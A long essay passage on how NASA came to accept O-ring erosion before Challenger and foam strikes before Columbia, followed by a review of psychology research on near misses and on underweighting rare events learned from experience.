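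The cycle is dangerous because reviewers take the previous acceptance as their baseline. After the cold flight of January 1985, they asked whether the damage fitted what they had already accepted instead of whether the joint met its design. Small steps could therefore add up to a large change in what the organization accepted. Marshall first let a single case of erosion pass without a review, then accepted erosion up to a calculated limit, and then accepted gas getting past the primary ring. It had also stopped reporting erosion to the shuttle program as an anomaly, so the program's managers had no anomaly reports to follow from one flight to the next.

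The engineers could go through this cycle without ignoring the evidence. In *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA's two shuttle losses, Vaughan gives three reasons the evidence did not alarm them. Signals were mixed when a flight with little or no damage followed a damaged one, which suggested that a fix had worked. They were weak when an event seemed too unusual to happen again, as with the cold of January 1985, which Thiokol described as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. They became routine when damage was frequent, and the damage then seemed to show that the machine was behaving as predicted.

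She adds two conditions that kept the cycle going. One is production pressure, which she treats as part of NASA's culture. The agency depended on Congress for money each year and had to keep to its schedule, and staff who had followed all the procedures believed they had done everything possible for safety. NASA did stop flights for problems it regarded as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but it would not stop them for a long study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. If she is right, the safe returns helped determine which problems people regarded as clear threats, as well as providing an excuse for decisions that the schedule had already settled.

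The flight record can explain why people continued to accept the joint, but not why they first accepted it. Thiokol dismissed joint rotation in 1977, four years before the first flight. Cost and a commitment to the existing design are more likely explanations for that decision. NASA had chosen Thiokol largely because its bid was cheap, and had praised the double O-ring as a feature that would save money.

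Vaughan's other condition is structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organization divides its work hides the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight. Senior reviewers depended on the booster project for their engineering analysis. The project passed its conclusions upward with less and less of the evidence, as when the 18 pages became one chart, and nobody needed to conceal anything. But Vaughan exaggerates when she writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings and their history. John Young, the chief of the astronaut office, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about", and NASA's chief engineer said that he would have insisted on a redesign if he had known.

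### Why partial erosion was not a safety factor

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman reports that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that special care might bring the rate just below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

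Engineers disagreed about the main engines, which burned liquid fuel. The manufacturer's engineers estimated a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and Marshall's estimated 1 in 300. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. The agency had little interest in such calculations. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything".

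Feynman's best-known argument is against the claim that the O-rings had a "safety factor of three". Gas had eroded a ring about a third of the way through its radius, and in tests a ring failed only when the cut was a full radius deep. But a safety factor is a reserve for loads and flaws that the designer cannot foresee. If engineers build a bridge to carry three times its expected load and a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, the design has already failed and the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. The O-rings were not meant to erode at all, so any erosion showed that the engineers did not understand what was happening, and the next case might be three times as deep.

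The mathematical model behind the erosion limit relied on a curve that Thiokol had fitted to data from a similar material, so it did not supply the missing understanding. Some of the measurements were twice as high as the curve and others were half as high. With that scatter alone, a predicted erosion of 0.090 inches could have meant 0.180 inches, more than even the most heavily cut test ring had survived.

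Feynman also found that standards had been relaxed for the main engines, where turbine blades were cracking. NASA's original rule allowed an engine to run for half as long as two sample engines had run without failure. NASA later set the limit for the blades at 1,375 seconds, a running time at which cracks had already appeared. Some then proposed to count only a broken blade as a failure and to treat a cracked one as a maintenance problem. No blade had broken from cracking, and Challenger's main engines worked properly on its last flight.

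### What the temperature record could have shown

The teleconference participants looked at a plot of O-ring damage against temperature that included only flights with damage in the field joints. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints it beside a complete version. The seven points on the incomplete plot form a rough U, with three damaged rings at 53°F, two at 75°F and one on each of the five flights in between, and show no clear effect of cold. The flights without damage were all at 66°F or above, so leaving them out removed most of the evidence that cold mattered.

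Including the flights without damage reveals a link between temperature and damage. All four flights below 65°F had field-joint damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4 percent.

The leak check could also explain the damage on the four cold flights, since all four came after Marshall had raised the test pressure for field joints to 200 psi. But the link between cold and damage remains among the fifteen missions flown with the higher pressure. Six of them had field-joint damage, and if temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest would all be among those six is 15 in 1,365, or about 1.1 percent. Boisjoly had proposed temperature as a cause before the launch, so this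 calculation would have tested an existing suspicion.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley applied logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with another quantity, to the 23 earlier flights with data. They estimated that launching at 31°F carried at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure, and that waiting until 60°F would have cut this to about 2 percent. The 13 percent figure relies on extending the curve to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, so it is much less certain than the conclusion that cold increased the damage.

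A 13 percent risk of killing the crew was far too high, but at that risk Challenger would still probably have returned safely. If it had, a manager reasoning as before could have cited 31°F as the new lowest temperature within flight experience.

### Rival explanations and the charge of hindsight

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision process. The officials who gave final approval did not know about the recent O-ring damage, Thiokol's original advice or its engineers' continuing opposition, and the Commission thought they were highly unlikely to have launched if they had known. This explains the January 28 decision well. It explains less well why flights continued after the previous summer, when headquarters heard a history of the problem that the Commission judged detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight.

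Engineers had been on both sides of the dispute over the joint in the years before the accident. In a June 1984 telephone conference that included Boisjoly, Marshall told Thiokol that the erosion made design changes necessary. Thiokol's engineers decided afterwards that they could not agree that a change was mandatory. By January 1986 the two organizations had switched positions, with Thiokol's engineers urging caution and Marshall defending the joint. Boisjoly's and McDonald's testimony supports a simpler account, in which managers overruled engineers who were right. The Commission accepted that account for the final night and concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer.

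In *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988), the management scholars William Starbuck and Frances Milliken argued that success makes organizations more confident and encourages them to trim safety margins that look unnecessary. Each change is a small experiment, and people may find the limit only when something fails. Starbuck and Milliken expected engineers and managers to disagree about this, because engineers are trained to build in margins and managers to avoid waste. Fine-tuning describes the engine-blade rules well. It fits the O-rings less closely, because nobody planned the erosion as a way to save money. People found reasons to tolerate it after it appeared.

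Hindsight makes the O-rings stand out more than they did at the time. Vaughan stresses that anomalies on many parts were normal on every mission. The decisions made sense to the people who made them, and the O-rings looked deviant mainly to outsiders after the accident. She therefore disagrees with those who blame a few reckless managers. She criticizes the Commission for holding individual middle managers responsible while leaving out the budget decisions of the White House and Congress, the agency's culture and the power that its hierarchy gave managers over engineers. On her account, replacing the managers would have left these causes in place.

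Hindsight doesn't account for all of the evidence, however. Ray's objections, the removal of the R, the launch constraint and Boisjoly's letter all date from before the accident, and each involved comparing the joint with NASA's or Thiokol's own standards. It was already clear before the accident that one ring had lost 0.171 inches to erosion when the predicted maximum was 0.090. No shuttle had been lost, and the Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". But 24 safe flights could not have ruled out a loss rate of one in nine, and the joints had been failing since 1981 by the designers' own measure, which was whether hot gas reached the O-rings.

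## Columbia: how foam strikes became a maintenance matter

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on February 1, 2003, while returning from a 16-day mission, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external tank and hit the left wing, and hot gas entered the wing through the damage during re-entry. Foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight in 1981. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) is the main account of how NASA came to treat these strikes as a maintenance matter.

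### The requirement and the record

The manufacturer covered the tank in foam because the liquid hydrogen and oxygen inside were so cold that thick ice would have formed on bare metal and could have broken off at launch. NASA's specifications barred the tank from shedding debris, apart from slight, normal wear from heat. They required the heat shield of the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a US penny dropped from just over a foot. Such a low requirement made sense only if the tank never shed anything but very small pieces.

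Columbia's first flight broke both requirements. NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles, and engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the shuttle for launch if they had expected so much debris. Foam kept coming off on later flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographic evidence of shedding on 65 of the 79 missions with pictures, and inferred it on the others from tile damage. Orbiters came back with an average of 143 gouges, 31 of them more than an inch across.

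Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand where a strut joined the tank to the orbiter. The Board found that the ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 percent. NASA had missed two of the seven until the Board made it review old film. Five of the seven were Columbia flights, which the Board explained mainly by Columbia's ramp having been photographed more often. NASA had pictures of the ramp from 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but from only 14 of Discovery's 30, so it probably missed other losses.

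Foam strikes worried people at first. In 1986 the shuttle program manager, Arnold Aldrich, cited an early series of them to the Rogers Commission as an example of how carefully NASA managed risk. Engineers had used a camera to trace the damage back to the tank, then discussed how much damage they could accept and repair.

### How the risk categories worked

In-Flight Anomaly was NASA's formal label for a problem that the agency had to resolve, or show to be harmless, before the next launch. NASA gave that label to the first known loss of foam from the bipod ramp, in June 1983. At the next flight readiness review, it closed the case because technicians had repaired the orbiter's tiles, and it did not require anyone to explain why the foam had come off.

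By the early 1990s NASA was calling foam damage a "turnaround issue", meaning a problem that adds work between flights without endangering the crew. Once people saw it that way, they treated even a badly gouged orbiter as a repair job, and its safe landing seemed to confirm that replacing the damaged tiles was enough.

A problem was "in-family" if NASA had experienced, analyzed and understood it before. Once performance outside the limits had occurred, the program could approve it as in-family, so one violation could serve as the precedent for the next. NASA used this reasoning to close the anomalies from two flights in 1993. In 1997 Columbia returned from another mission with 308 hits, and NASA classed the damage as "out-of-family", or outside the expected range. Over the next nine missions the tank's engineers thinned the foam in the affected area and made vent holes in it. NASA closed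 the anomaly when shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". The Board found that this was simply the level of earlier flights, so NASA was using the average of past violations as its standard.

An "accepted risk" was a threat that NASA understood, could not eliminate, and considered unlikely to recur. Foam did not meet this definition, because it came off on most flights and NASA did not understand why. In June 1992, a piece of bipod foam measuring about 26 by 10 inches broke away and left the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. The office responsible for integrating the shuttle's parts still called the damage an accepted risk, while the office in charge of the tank said the same event was "not considered a flight or safety issue". These classifications conflicted on whether there was a threat, but either was enough to let the next shuttle fly.

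Under these labels, engineers could keep working on the foam but had no deadline for fixing it. In March 1992, NASA for the first time launched a shuttle while a foam anomaly from the previous flight was still unresolved. NASA's rules required redoing a hazard analysis after a change in design or parts but not after an anomaly, so the official analysis of debris could stay the same while the damage accumulated.

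### The October 2002 decision

NASA numbered its missions in the order it planned them, but they did not always fly in that order. Columbia's last mission, STS-107, launched after STS-112 and STS-113.

On October 7, 2002, 33 seconds after STS-112 lifted off, a 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of foam from the bipod ramp hit one of the booster rockets. It tore a gouge about three inches deep in the insulation on the ring that attached the booster to the tank. The group that reviewed launch photographs recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done after every earlier bipod loss it had noticed. The program's control board, chaired by shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore, declined and instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy by December 5. The next shuttle, STS-113, was due to launch on November 10. The deadline later slipped until after STS-107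 was due back, so two crews would fly before anyone had to explain the loss. If the ramp shed foam on one flight in ten, the chance of at least one more loss on those two flights was 19 percent.

At the readiness review for STS-113 on October 31, the tank project's manager, Jerry Smelser, presented the case for flying. His slides claimed that foam had never been a "Safety of Flight" issue and had caused no such damage in 112 flights. He also said, wrongly, that the ramp's design and manufacture had not changed. The headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the same area would not shed foam. It counted losses over only 61 flights, which left out three known earlier losses, and treated the two ramps as equally likely to fail, although nobody had ever seen the right one lose foam.

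By the same calculation that gave one in nine for the shuttle's first 24 flights, 112 safe flights are consistent with foam destroying up to 2.6 percent of missions, or one in 38. That count also combines flights that shed popcorn-sized fragments with flights that shed pieces as large as a briefcase. The relevant flights for judging the risk from a large piece were those on which the bipod ramp had broken apart. There had been six, including two on which nobody had noticed the damage and one, STS-112, on which the foam had missed the orbiter. Six harmless events can rule out only a risk above 39 percent.

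Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, questioned the tank project's reasoning. The reviewers replaced "not a safety-of-flight issue" with "accepted risk" and approved the launch. The new wording was more honest, but nobody changed the tank or updated the hazard analysis. STS-113 launched at night, and there were no useful pictures. The papers for the STS-107 review did not mention the foam, because the rules required discussion of open anomalies but not of open actions such as this one.

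Schedule pressure is another possible explanation. NASA had promised the White House and Congress that it would launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by February 19, 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. STS-113 also had to collect a station crew before they exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit. The Board thought these pressures had probably affected the decision, but it worded the finding cautiously, and upper management denied any undue pressure. By late 2002 a good safety record and a tight schedule both favoured launching, so it is impossible to tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

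### Sixteen days in orbit

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. The next morning, photo analysts saw in launch footage that a large object had hit the left wing about 82 seconds into the flight. No camera had a clear view of the impact, partly because one lens was out of focus. Engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, formed a Debris Assessment Team. United Space Alliance initially classed the strike as out-of-family. The Board later estimated that the foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches, weighed about 1.7 pounds and hit at around 700 feet per second. Its energy was about two million times what the design specification allowed.

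To estimate the damage to the tiles, a Boeing engineer used a formula called Crater, which gives the depth p of the hole a projectile makes:

p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) · ρt^(1/6))

L, d and ρ are the projectile's length, diameter and density. V is its speed at right angles to the surface, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and ρt are the tile's strength and density. Engineers had checked the formula against test projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, and this foam was 400 times larger than the largest of them. The engineer had used Crater only twice before and had doubts about applying it here.

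The Crater formula predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted this result, saying that the formula ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile and had overestimated damage in tests. But nobody had tested whether it would also overestimate the damage from a piece of foam 400 times larger than the test pieces.

The wing's leading edge was made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard, heat-resistant material. For these panels the team used a similar formula, based on tests with ice, which predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the foam would not break through because it is less dense than ice, and they did not analyze the panels further. In both calculations the engineers explained away a warning from their tools, much as Thiokol had explained away the O-ring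 erosion, but the Columbia engineers knew their evidence was thin and asked for more.

To get better evidence, NASA and contractor staff made three separate requests for the military to photograph Columbia's wing in orbit, from the ground or by satellite.

1. On January 17 Bob Page, who chaired the photo analysis group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center.
2. On January 21 Bob White of United Space Alliance, prompted by his employees on the Debris Assessment Team, telephoned Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle integration.
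3. Later that day Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, emailed his own engineering managers and asked whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

Hale and Austin contacted the Defense Department, which began to prepare. On the morning of January 22 Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures. The managers she asked said they had none. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said publicly that she had not known the team wanted pictures.

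The engineers then heard that they needed a "mandatory" reason for the photographs. This meant showing that the damage was serious, but they wanted the photographs because they could not tell how bad it was. Rocha wrote an email saying the refusal was "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass his managers.

According to notes that the Board obtained, Ham said that pictures were pointless because nothing could be done about any damage. Nobody had studied whether rescue or repair was possible. If both had been impossible, Ham's reasoning would have been sound, because a check is worth doing only if noticing a failure can prevent the loss. After the accident, the Board had NASA work out how Atlantis might have collected the crew or how astronauts might have patched the wing, and the Board concluded that the crew might have returned safely.

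Not all managers thought foam was harmless. On January 22 Ham asked whether its low density ruled out dangerous damage. Austin answered "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist whom managers trusted, wrote that a large enough hit at any of 200 to 400 places among the roughly 23,000 tiles on the underside could destroy the shuttle. But he expected a gouge like the ones two or three earlier large pieces of foam had made. He was not an expert on the carbon panels.

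On January 21 Ham reread the argument for launching STS-113 and wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". She was preparing for the next mission, which NASA would have to delay if that argument failed. She rejected the reasoning behind the earlier decision but did not reconsider its conclusion that foam was no danger to the crew.

So many engineers attended the team's presentation of its findings on January 24 that some stood in the hallway. An hour later, a manager who had heard the presentation gave Ham's group a short spoken summary and mentioned the uncertainty. Ham asked whether the strike was only a turnaround issue, and he agreed that it was. The official minutes left out the discussion. Flight controllers had already emailed Columbia's commander and pilot that the strike was "not even worth mentioning", except that a reporter might ask about it.

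### How closely it resembled Challenger

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that several practices from the time of the 1986 Challenger accident had returned before Columbia was lost, including too little concern about departures from expected performance, a silent safety organization and schedule pressure. It also used Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" to describe how NASA had handled foam strikes, with the same cycle of warning, review and acceptance that she found in the O-ring decisions. Like Thiokol's engineers, the Debris Assessment Team had to prove that there was danger, but the shuttle was already in orbit.

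The foam and O-ring histories differ most in how much opposition there was. The Board's account of the foam strikes contains nothing like the written warnings that Boisjoly and Marshall's engineers had given about the O-rings. The investigators of a damaging strike in 1988 had recommended design changes to reduce debris, and O'Connor had challenged the 2002 rationale, but nobody is on record as trying to ground the fleet over foam. Even during the flight, the engineers who wanted photographs did not predict disaster. By January 27 Rocha and his colleagues had agreed, on the evidence they had, that the strike was not a safety-of-flight issue. The story of managers overruling engineers who knew better therefore fits Columbia less well than it fits the night before Challenger's launch.

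Feynman had compared NASA's trust in earlier safe flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next. The comparison is a fair criticism of the statistical reasoning, but it poorly describes what Columbia's managers believed. A player of Russian roulette knows there is a bullet, whereas most of the managers thought foam of this size could cause only repairable damage. They declined the photographs because they expected to learn nothing important from them. A sincere belief like this is harder to correct than a gamble, because people who believe they are safe have no reason to look for evidence of danger.

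### The problem of studying only disasters

Challenger and Columbia are famous because they were lost, and investigators who work backwards from an accident will nearly always find earlier warnings that people accepted. Those accepted warnings explain the accident only if they are less common where nothing went wrong. In 2003 the Board counted 5,396 hazards on NASA's list of critical items for the shuttle, and the agency had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. Most of the hazards NASA tolerated never destroyed anything, so someone who predicted a disaster from each accepted anomaly would have been wrong almost every time.

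A better test is to compare the foam with problems that led NASA to stop flying. The Board described the program as in most cases "extremely aggressive in reducing threats to safety". In the summer of 2002, only months before the accident, technicians found problems during routine maintenance on Discovery. Columbia was four weeks from its planned launch, and NASA grounded the entire fleet. The program's schedule chart for the period lists cracks in the engine flowliners, which smooth the flow of propellant into the main engines. The grounding used up much of the time left before the Node 2 deadline, and the Board thought NASA had handled the problems well.

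Schedule pressure alone therefore cannot explain why NASA tolerated the foam, because the same program accepted a costly delay for the cracks. The comparison is imperfect, since the schedule had tightened by October. The cracks and the foam also differed in at least two other ways. Foam had a 21-year history of apparently harmless strikes, and normalization of deviance predicts that such a history would make managers more tolerant of it. But the cracks were near the main engines, and after Challenger, managers had paid most attention to dangers during the climb to orbit. If that focus explains the difference, foam would have received little attention even with a short record. This one comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

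Comparing one debris strike with another holds more factors constant. On December 2, 1988, two months after shuttle flights resumed following the Challenger disaster, a piece of insulation from a booster's nose hit Atlantis. The next day, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robot arm. Their commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, said that Atlantis looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun. It landed with 707 gouges and one tile missing. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate, and Gibson thought the heat might have burned through if the plate had not been there.

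In 2003 managers again learned of a large strike on the second day of a flight, but this time they ordered no inspection. The Board treated the contrast as a failure of institutional memory. Another 14 years without a loss from debris may also have weakened the habit of looking. But Columbia carried no robot arm on its last flight, so an inspection would have required a spacewalk or military photographs. That added difficulty may explain part of the difference.

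After the near burn-through of 1988, NASA introduced an improved material on the booster's nose and closed the case before the next flight. That dealt with one source of debris, but the orbiter was no better able to withstand a hit from another. The near burn-through might have been expected to raise lasting concern about debris, but when a shuttle lands, people can treat a near miss as evidence that the design can take the damage rather than as evidence of danger.

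Critics can fault NASA's reasoning without hindsight, although they need hindsight to know which anomaly would kill a crew. In 1999 a NASA-appointed assessment team warned that the program was using past success to justify greater risk. In October 2002, reviewers could have found the mistakes in Smelser's presentation and in the 99 percent estimate, which would still have been mistakes if the foam had missed Columbia's wing.

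Ranking foam below other dangers before the launch also had some support. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that tile failures would destroy a shuttle about once in 1,000 flights, with debris responsible for 40 percent of that risk, or one loss in 2,500 flights. The engineers' estimate for all causes was much higher, at one in 100. But the debris figure was an average over all flights, including the many without a large strike. If large bipod losses happened on one flight in ten and accounted for all of the debris risk, the chance of disaster on a flight with such a loss would be one in 250. The 1990 estimate also covered only the tiles, and on January 17 the photographs suggested that the foam might have hit the leading edge.

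## Experiments on near misses and rare failures

When Atlantis landed safely in 1988 with 707 gouges, NASA fixed one source of debris and closed the case. Nobody can rerun that decision with a different ending to see how much the safe landing reassured people, but in an experiment, researchers can give comparable groups the same story with different endings and compare their judgements.

### Judging a decision by its outcome

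Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. Each participant read one version of the story, in which the manager's decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed. Only chance separated the near miss from the failure, so participants were largely rewarding luck. The NASA group showed the same pattern as the students, even though it knew far more about spaceflight than most of them.

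Rating managers by results is common, and some participants may have thought they were being asked to do that. Dillon and Tinsley still see a missed opportunity, because an organization that treats a near miss as a success has no reason to question the decisions behind it.

Dillon and Tinsley's second set of studies tested whether near misses also change what people do next. Participants planned the daily operations of a rover and could look up estimates of possible damage to its wheels. According to the published screens, both groups in one experiment received failure data, but only one also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Participants with the near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option.

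A harmless escape is some evidence of safety, so a small shift towards risk could have been reasonable. Suppose the chance of losing a rover in a storm is either 10 or 40 percent, and both seem equally likely. The average risk is then 25 percent. After the rover survives one storm, the lower figure becomes 60 percent likely and the average falls to 22 percent. After an update of that size, someone who had been undecided might sensibly drive through the next storm, but a clear decision would rarely change.

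Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this kind of updating was not the main cause. People with near-miss information felt the risk was lower but did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules. If so, an overseer could quote the correct failure rate and still act as if it were lower.

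### Near misses that reassure and near misses that warn

The same researchers and a colleague then studied natural hazards in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011). People who learned that they had escaped an earlier hazard by luck took less protective action against a flood or hurricane. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, the effect appeared among professional risk experts as well as the general public.

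Near misses do not always reassure people. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect depends on whether people see a disaster that did not happen, so the system seems able to withstand the hazard, or one that almost happened, so the system seems to have been close to failing. The researchers call these resilient and vulnerable near misses. Their scenarios included a household facing a hurricane, a cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig in the path of a storm.

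When a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a town, a family that comes home to an untouched house may conclude that the house is safe. If the family instead finds a fallen tree where the car is usually parked, the same storm looks like a narrow escape. Dillon reports in *Close encounters*, an article for people who work on disaster risk, that people who see an event as a resilient near miss are less likely to prepare for the next hazard. Those who also learn how the event almost caused harm are more likely to act than those who hear only the reassuring account.

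How people respond to a near miss therefore depends partly on how it is framed. But the comparison doesn't show whether a frightening near miss makes people more careful than no near miss would, or whether the warning only cancels the reassurance. Dillon writes that information about harm "counteracts" the basic effect, which could mean either.

Managers saw the O-ring damage before Challenger as evidence of a safety margin, while Feynman saw it as evidence of a failed design. A history of near misses therefore doesn't by itself predict complacency. Much depends on who explains the event to everyone else and what they emphasize. Dillon says that research still needs to establish which interpretation a group adopts when its members have had different kinds of near miss.

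These experiments also make the right answer clearer than it usually is at work. Tinsley and colleagues counted only good outcomes that depended on chance as near misses, and excluded disasters averted by a last-minute effort. Outside the laboratory, a near miss may end harmlessly because a defence worked, which justifies some extra confidence in that defence. An overseer often has to work out whether luck or the defence prevented the harm, and people who want to continue have a reason to credit the defence.

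### Learning the odds from experience

People can also underestimate a danger without having a near miss, because they have not yet seen the rare failure. Psychologists distinguish between decisions from description, in which people are given the odds, and decisions from experience, in which they learn the odds by watching outcomes. A parent may read that about one child in 14,000 has seizures after a certain vaccine. A doctor has access to the same figure, but has also seen many vaccinated children and probably no seizures.

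*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two ways of learning in an experiment with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons. Each press drew an outcome from that button's hidden distribution, and the students could press as often as they liked before choosing one button for a real payoff.

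In one problem, students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. This resembles an overseer's choice between the small, certain effort of a check and the risk of a rare, serious failure. Only 36 percent of the students who read the odds gambled, compared with 72 percent of those who learned by pressing buttons.

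In another problem, students could lose 3 points for certain or take an 80 percent chance of losing 4. The rare event was now the good outcome, losing nothing. When the odds were described to them, 72 percent of students gambled, compared with 44 percent of those who learned from experience, so experience had not simply made students reckless. In both problems, the students who sampled chose as if the rare event mattered less than its probability warranted, which psychologists call underweighting.

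Hertwig and colleagues found that the students stopped sampling early, after a median of 15 draws across both buttons. On average across the six problems, 78 percent of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the rare 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss too seldom took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 (46 percent) who saw it at least as often as expected. That 46 percent is not far above the 36 percent among students who had read the odds. In this problem, seeing the loss too seldom by chance could therefore explain most of the difference between students who sampled and students who read the odds, but the groups are too small to be sure.

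The same thing happens with longer records if the failure is rarer. Suppose a system fails on 1 percent of trials and an overseer watches 50 of them. The chance of seeing no failure is

0.99^50 = 0.605

or 60.5 percent. If 100 overseers each watched 50 separate trials, about 60 would see no failure, 31 would see one and 9 would see two or more. Together they would expect to record 50 failures in 5,000 trials, which is exactly the true rate. But most of them would personally know only a system that had never failed, while the unlucky minority would think it worse than it is.

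The 60 overseers would be wrong only if they concluded from 50 clean trials that the system does not fail, since a run that short is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6 percent. An overseer who also knew the results of the other 99 would have a much better estimate than one who relied on personal experience.

A long record does not remove the problem if people give more weight to recent trials. After 500 trials of the same system, an overseer has a 99.3 percent chance of having seen at least one failure. But the chance that the latest 20 trials contain none is 82 percent. Hertwig and colleagues found signs of a recency effect when they divided each student's draws in half. The average payoffs in the second half predicted 75 percent of final choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half.

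### How much sampling explains

Critics of these experiments questioned whether people were misjudging rare events, because a small sample may be enough to explain why someone who never sees a failure acts as though there are none. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, trace this argument to Fox and Hadar and reply that the effect goes beyond sampling error. Showing overseers a larger record should correct their choices if small samples are the whole cause, but it will help less if people also give too little weight to failures they have seen.

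*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, is the largest review of the evidence and supports a mixture of the two. It combined 80 data sets with more than 6,000 participants and 70,000 choices. On average, choices from description and experience differed by 9.7 percentage points in the direction that underweighting predicts. Sampling error from small samples was the largest cause. In studies that let people decide when to stop, they took a median of 20 draws and missed at least one possible outcome in 36 percent of trials.

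The gap remained when researchers reduced or removed sampling error, for example by making everyone draw 100 times or by matching the sampled frequencies to the true odds. It averaged 14.8 points across those experiments, ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. That is higher than the overall 9.7, but the two figures come from different sets of studies, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much sampling error contributes. The gap also persisted in 3,681 trials that Wulff and colleagues picked out because people had by chance seen frequencies within a tenth of the true ones. So although sampling error can produce the gap by itself, other causes must also contribute.

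Recency is a less certain explanation. Wulff and colleagues counted 21 studies that tested for it. Ten found it, nine did not, and two found that early outcomes mattered more. It appeared mainly when people chose when to stop sampling. An overseer who decides that the record is good enough to stop checking makes that choice, but a guard who watches a screen until the shift ends does not.

The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a safe option and a risky one, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap nearly disappeared on one measure and shrank considerably on another. An overseer's decision whether to check the automation looks more like the first type of choice, which suggests that the bias could be strong. But checking is not fully safe, because a check can miss a failure. The participants also played for small sums, and the failures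 that worry an airline or a reactor operator are much rarer than anything a student could meet in 20 draws.

### What people and organizations do after real near misses

The clearest evidence against the laboratory findings is a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, which Dillon describes. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the coast later that year. If a harmless miss reliably bred complacency, people who had evacuated unnecessarily for Bertha should have been reluctant to leave again. Dow and Cutter looked for this "cry wolf" effect and did not find it; the unnecessary evacuations played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran.

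Dow and Cutter studied real evacuations, so their result deserves weight against experiments in which people read about imaginary storms. But it involves only one previous miss, so it is weak evidence about people who have sat out ten storms in a row. People may also have seen Bertha as a false alarm by the forecasters rather than as proof that their houses could withstand a hurricane.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, used safety data from 64 airlines for 1990 to 2007 to examine whether US carriers learned from near misses at a time when fatal accidents had become extremely rare. According to a university release carried by Newswise, airlines improved their safety after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but improved after near misses only when the signs of danger were obvious.

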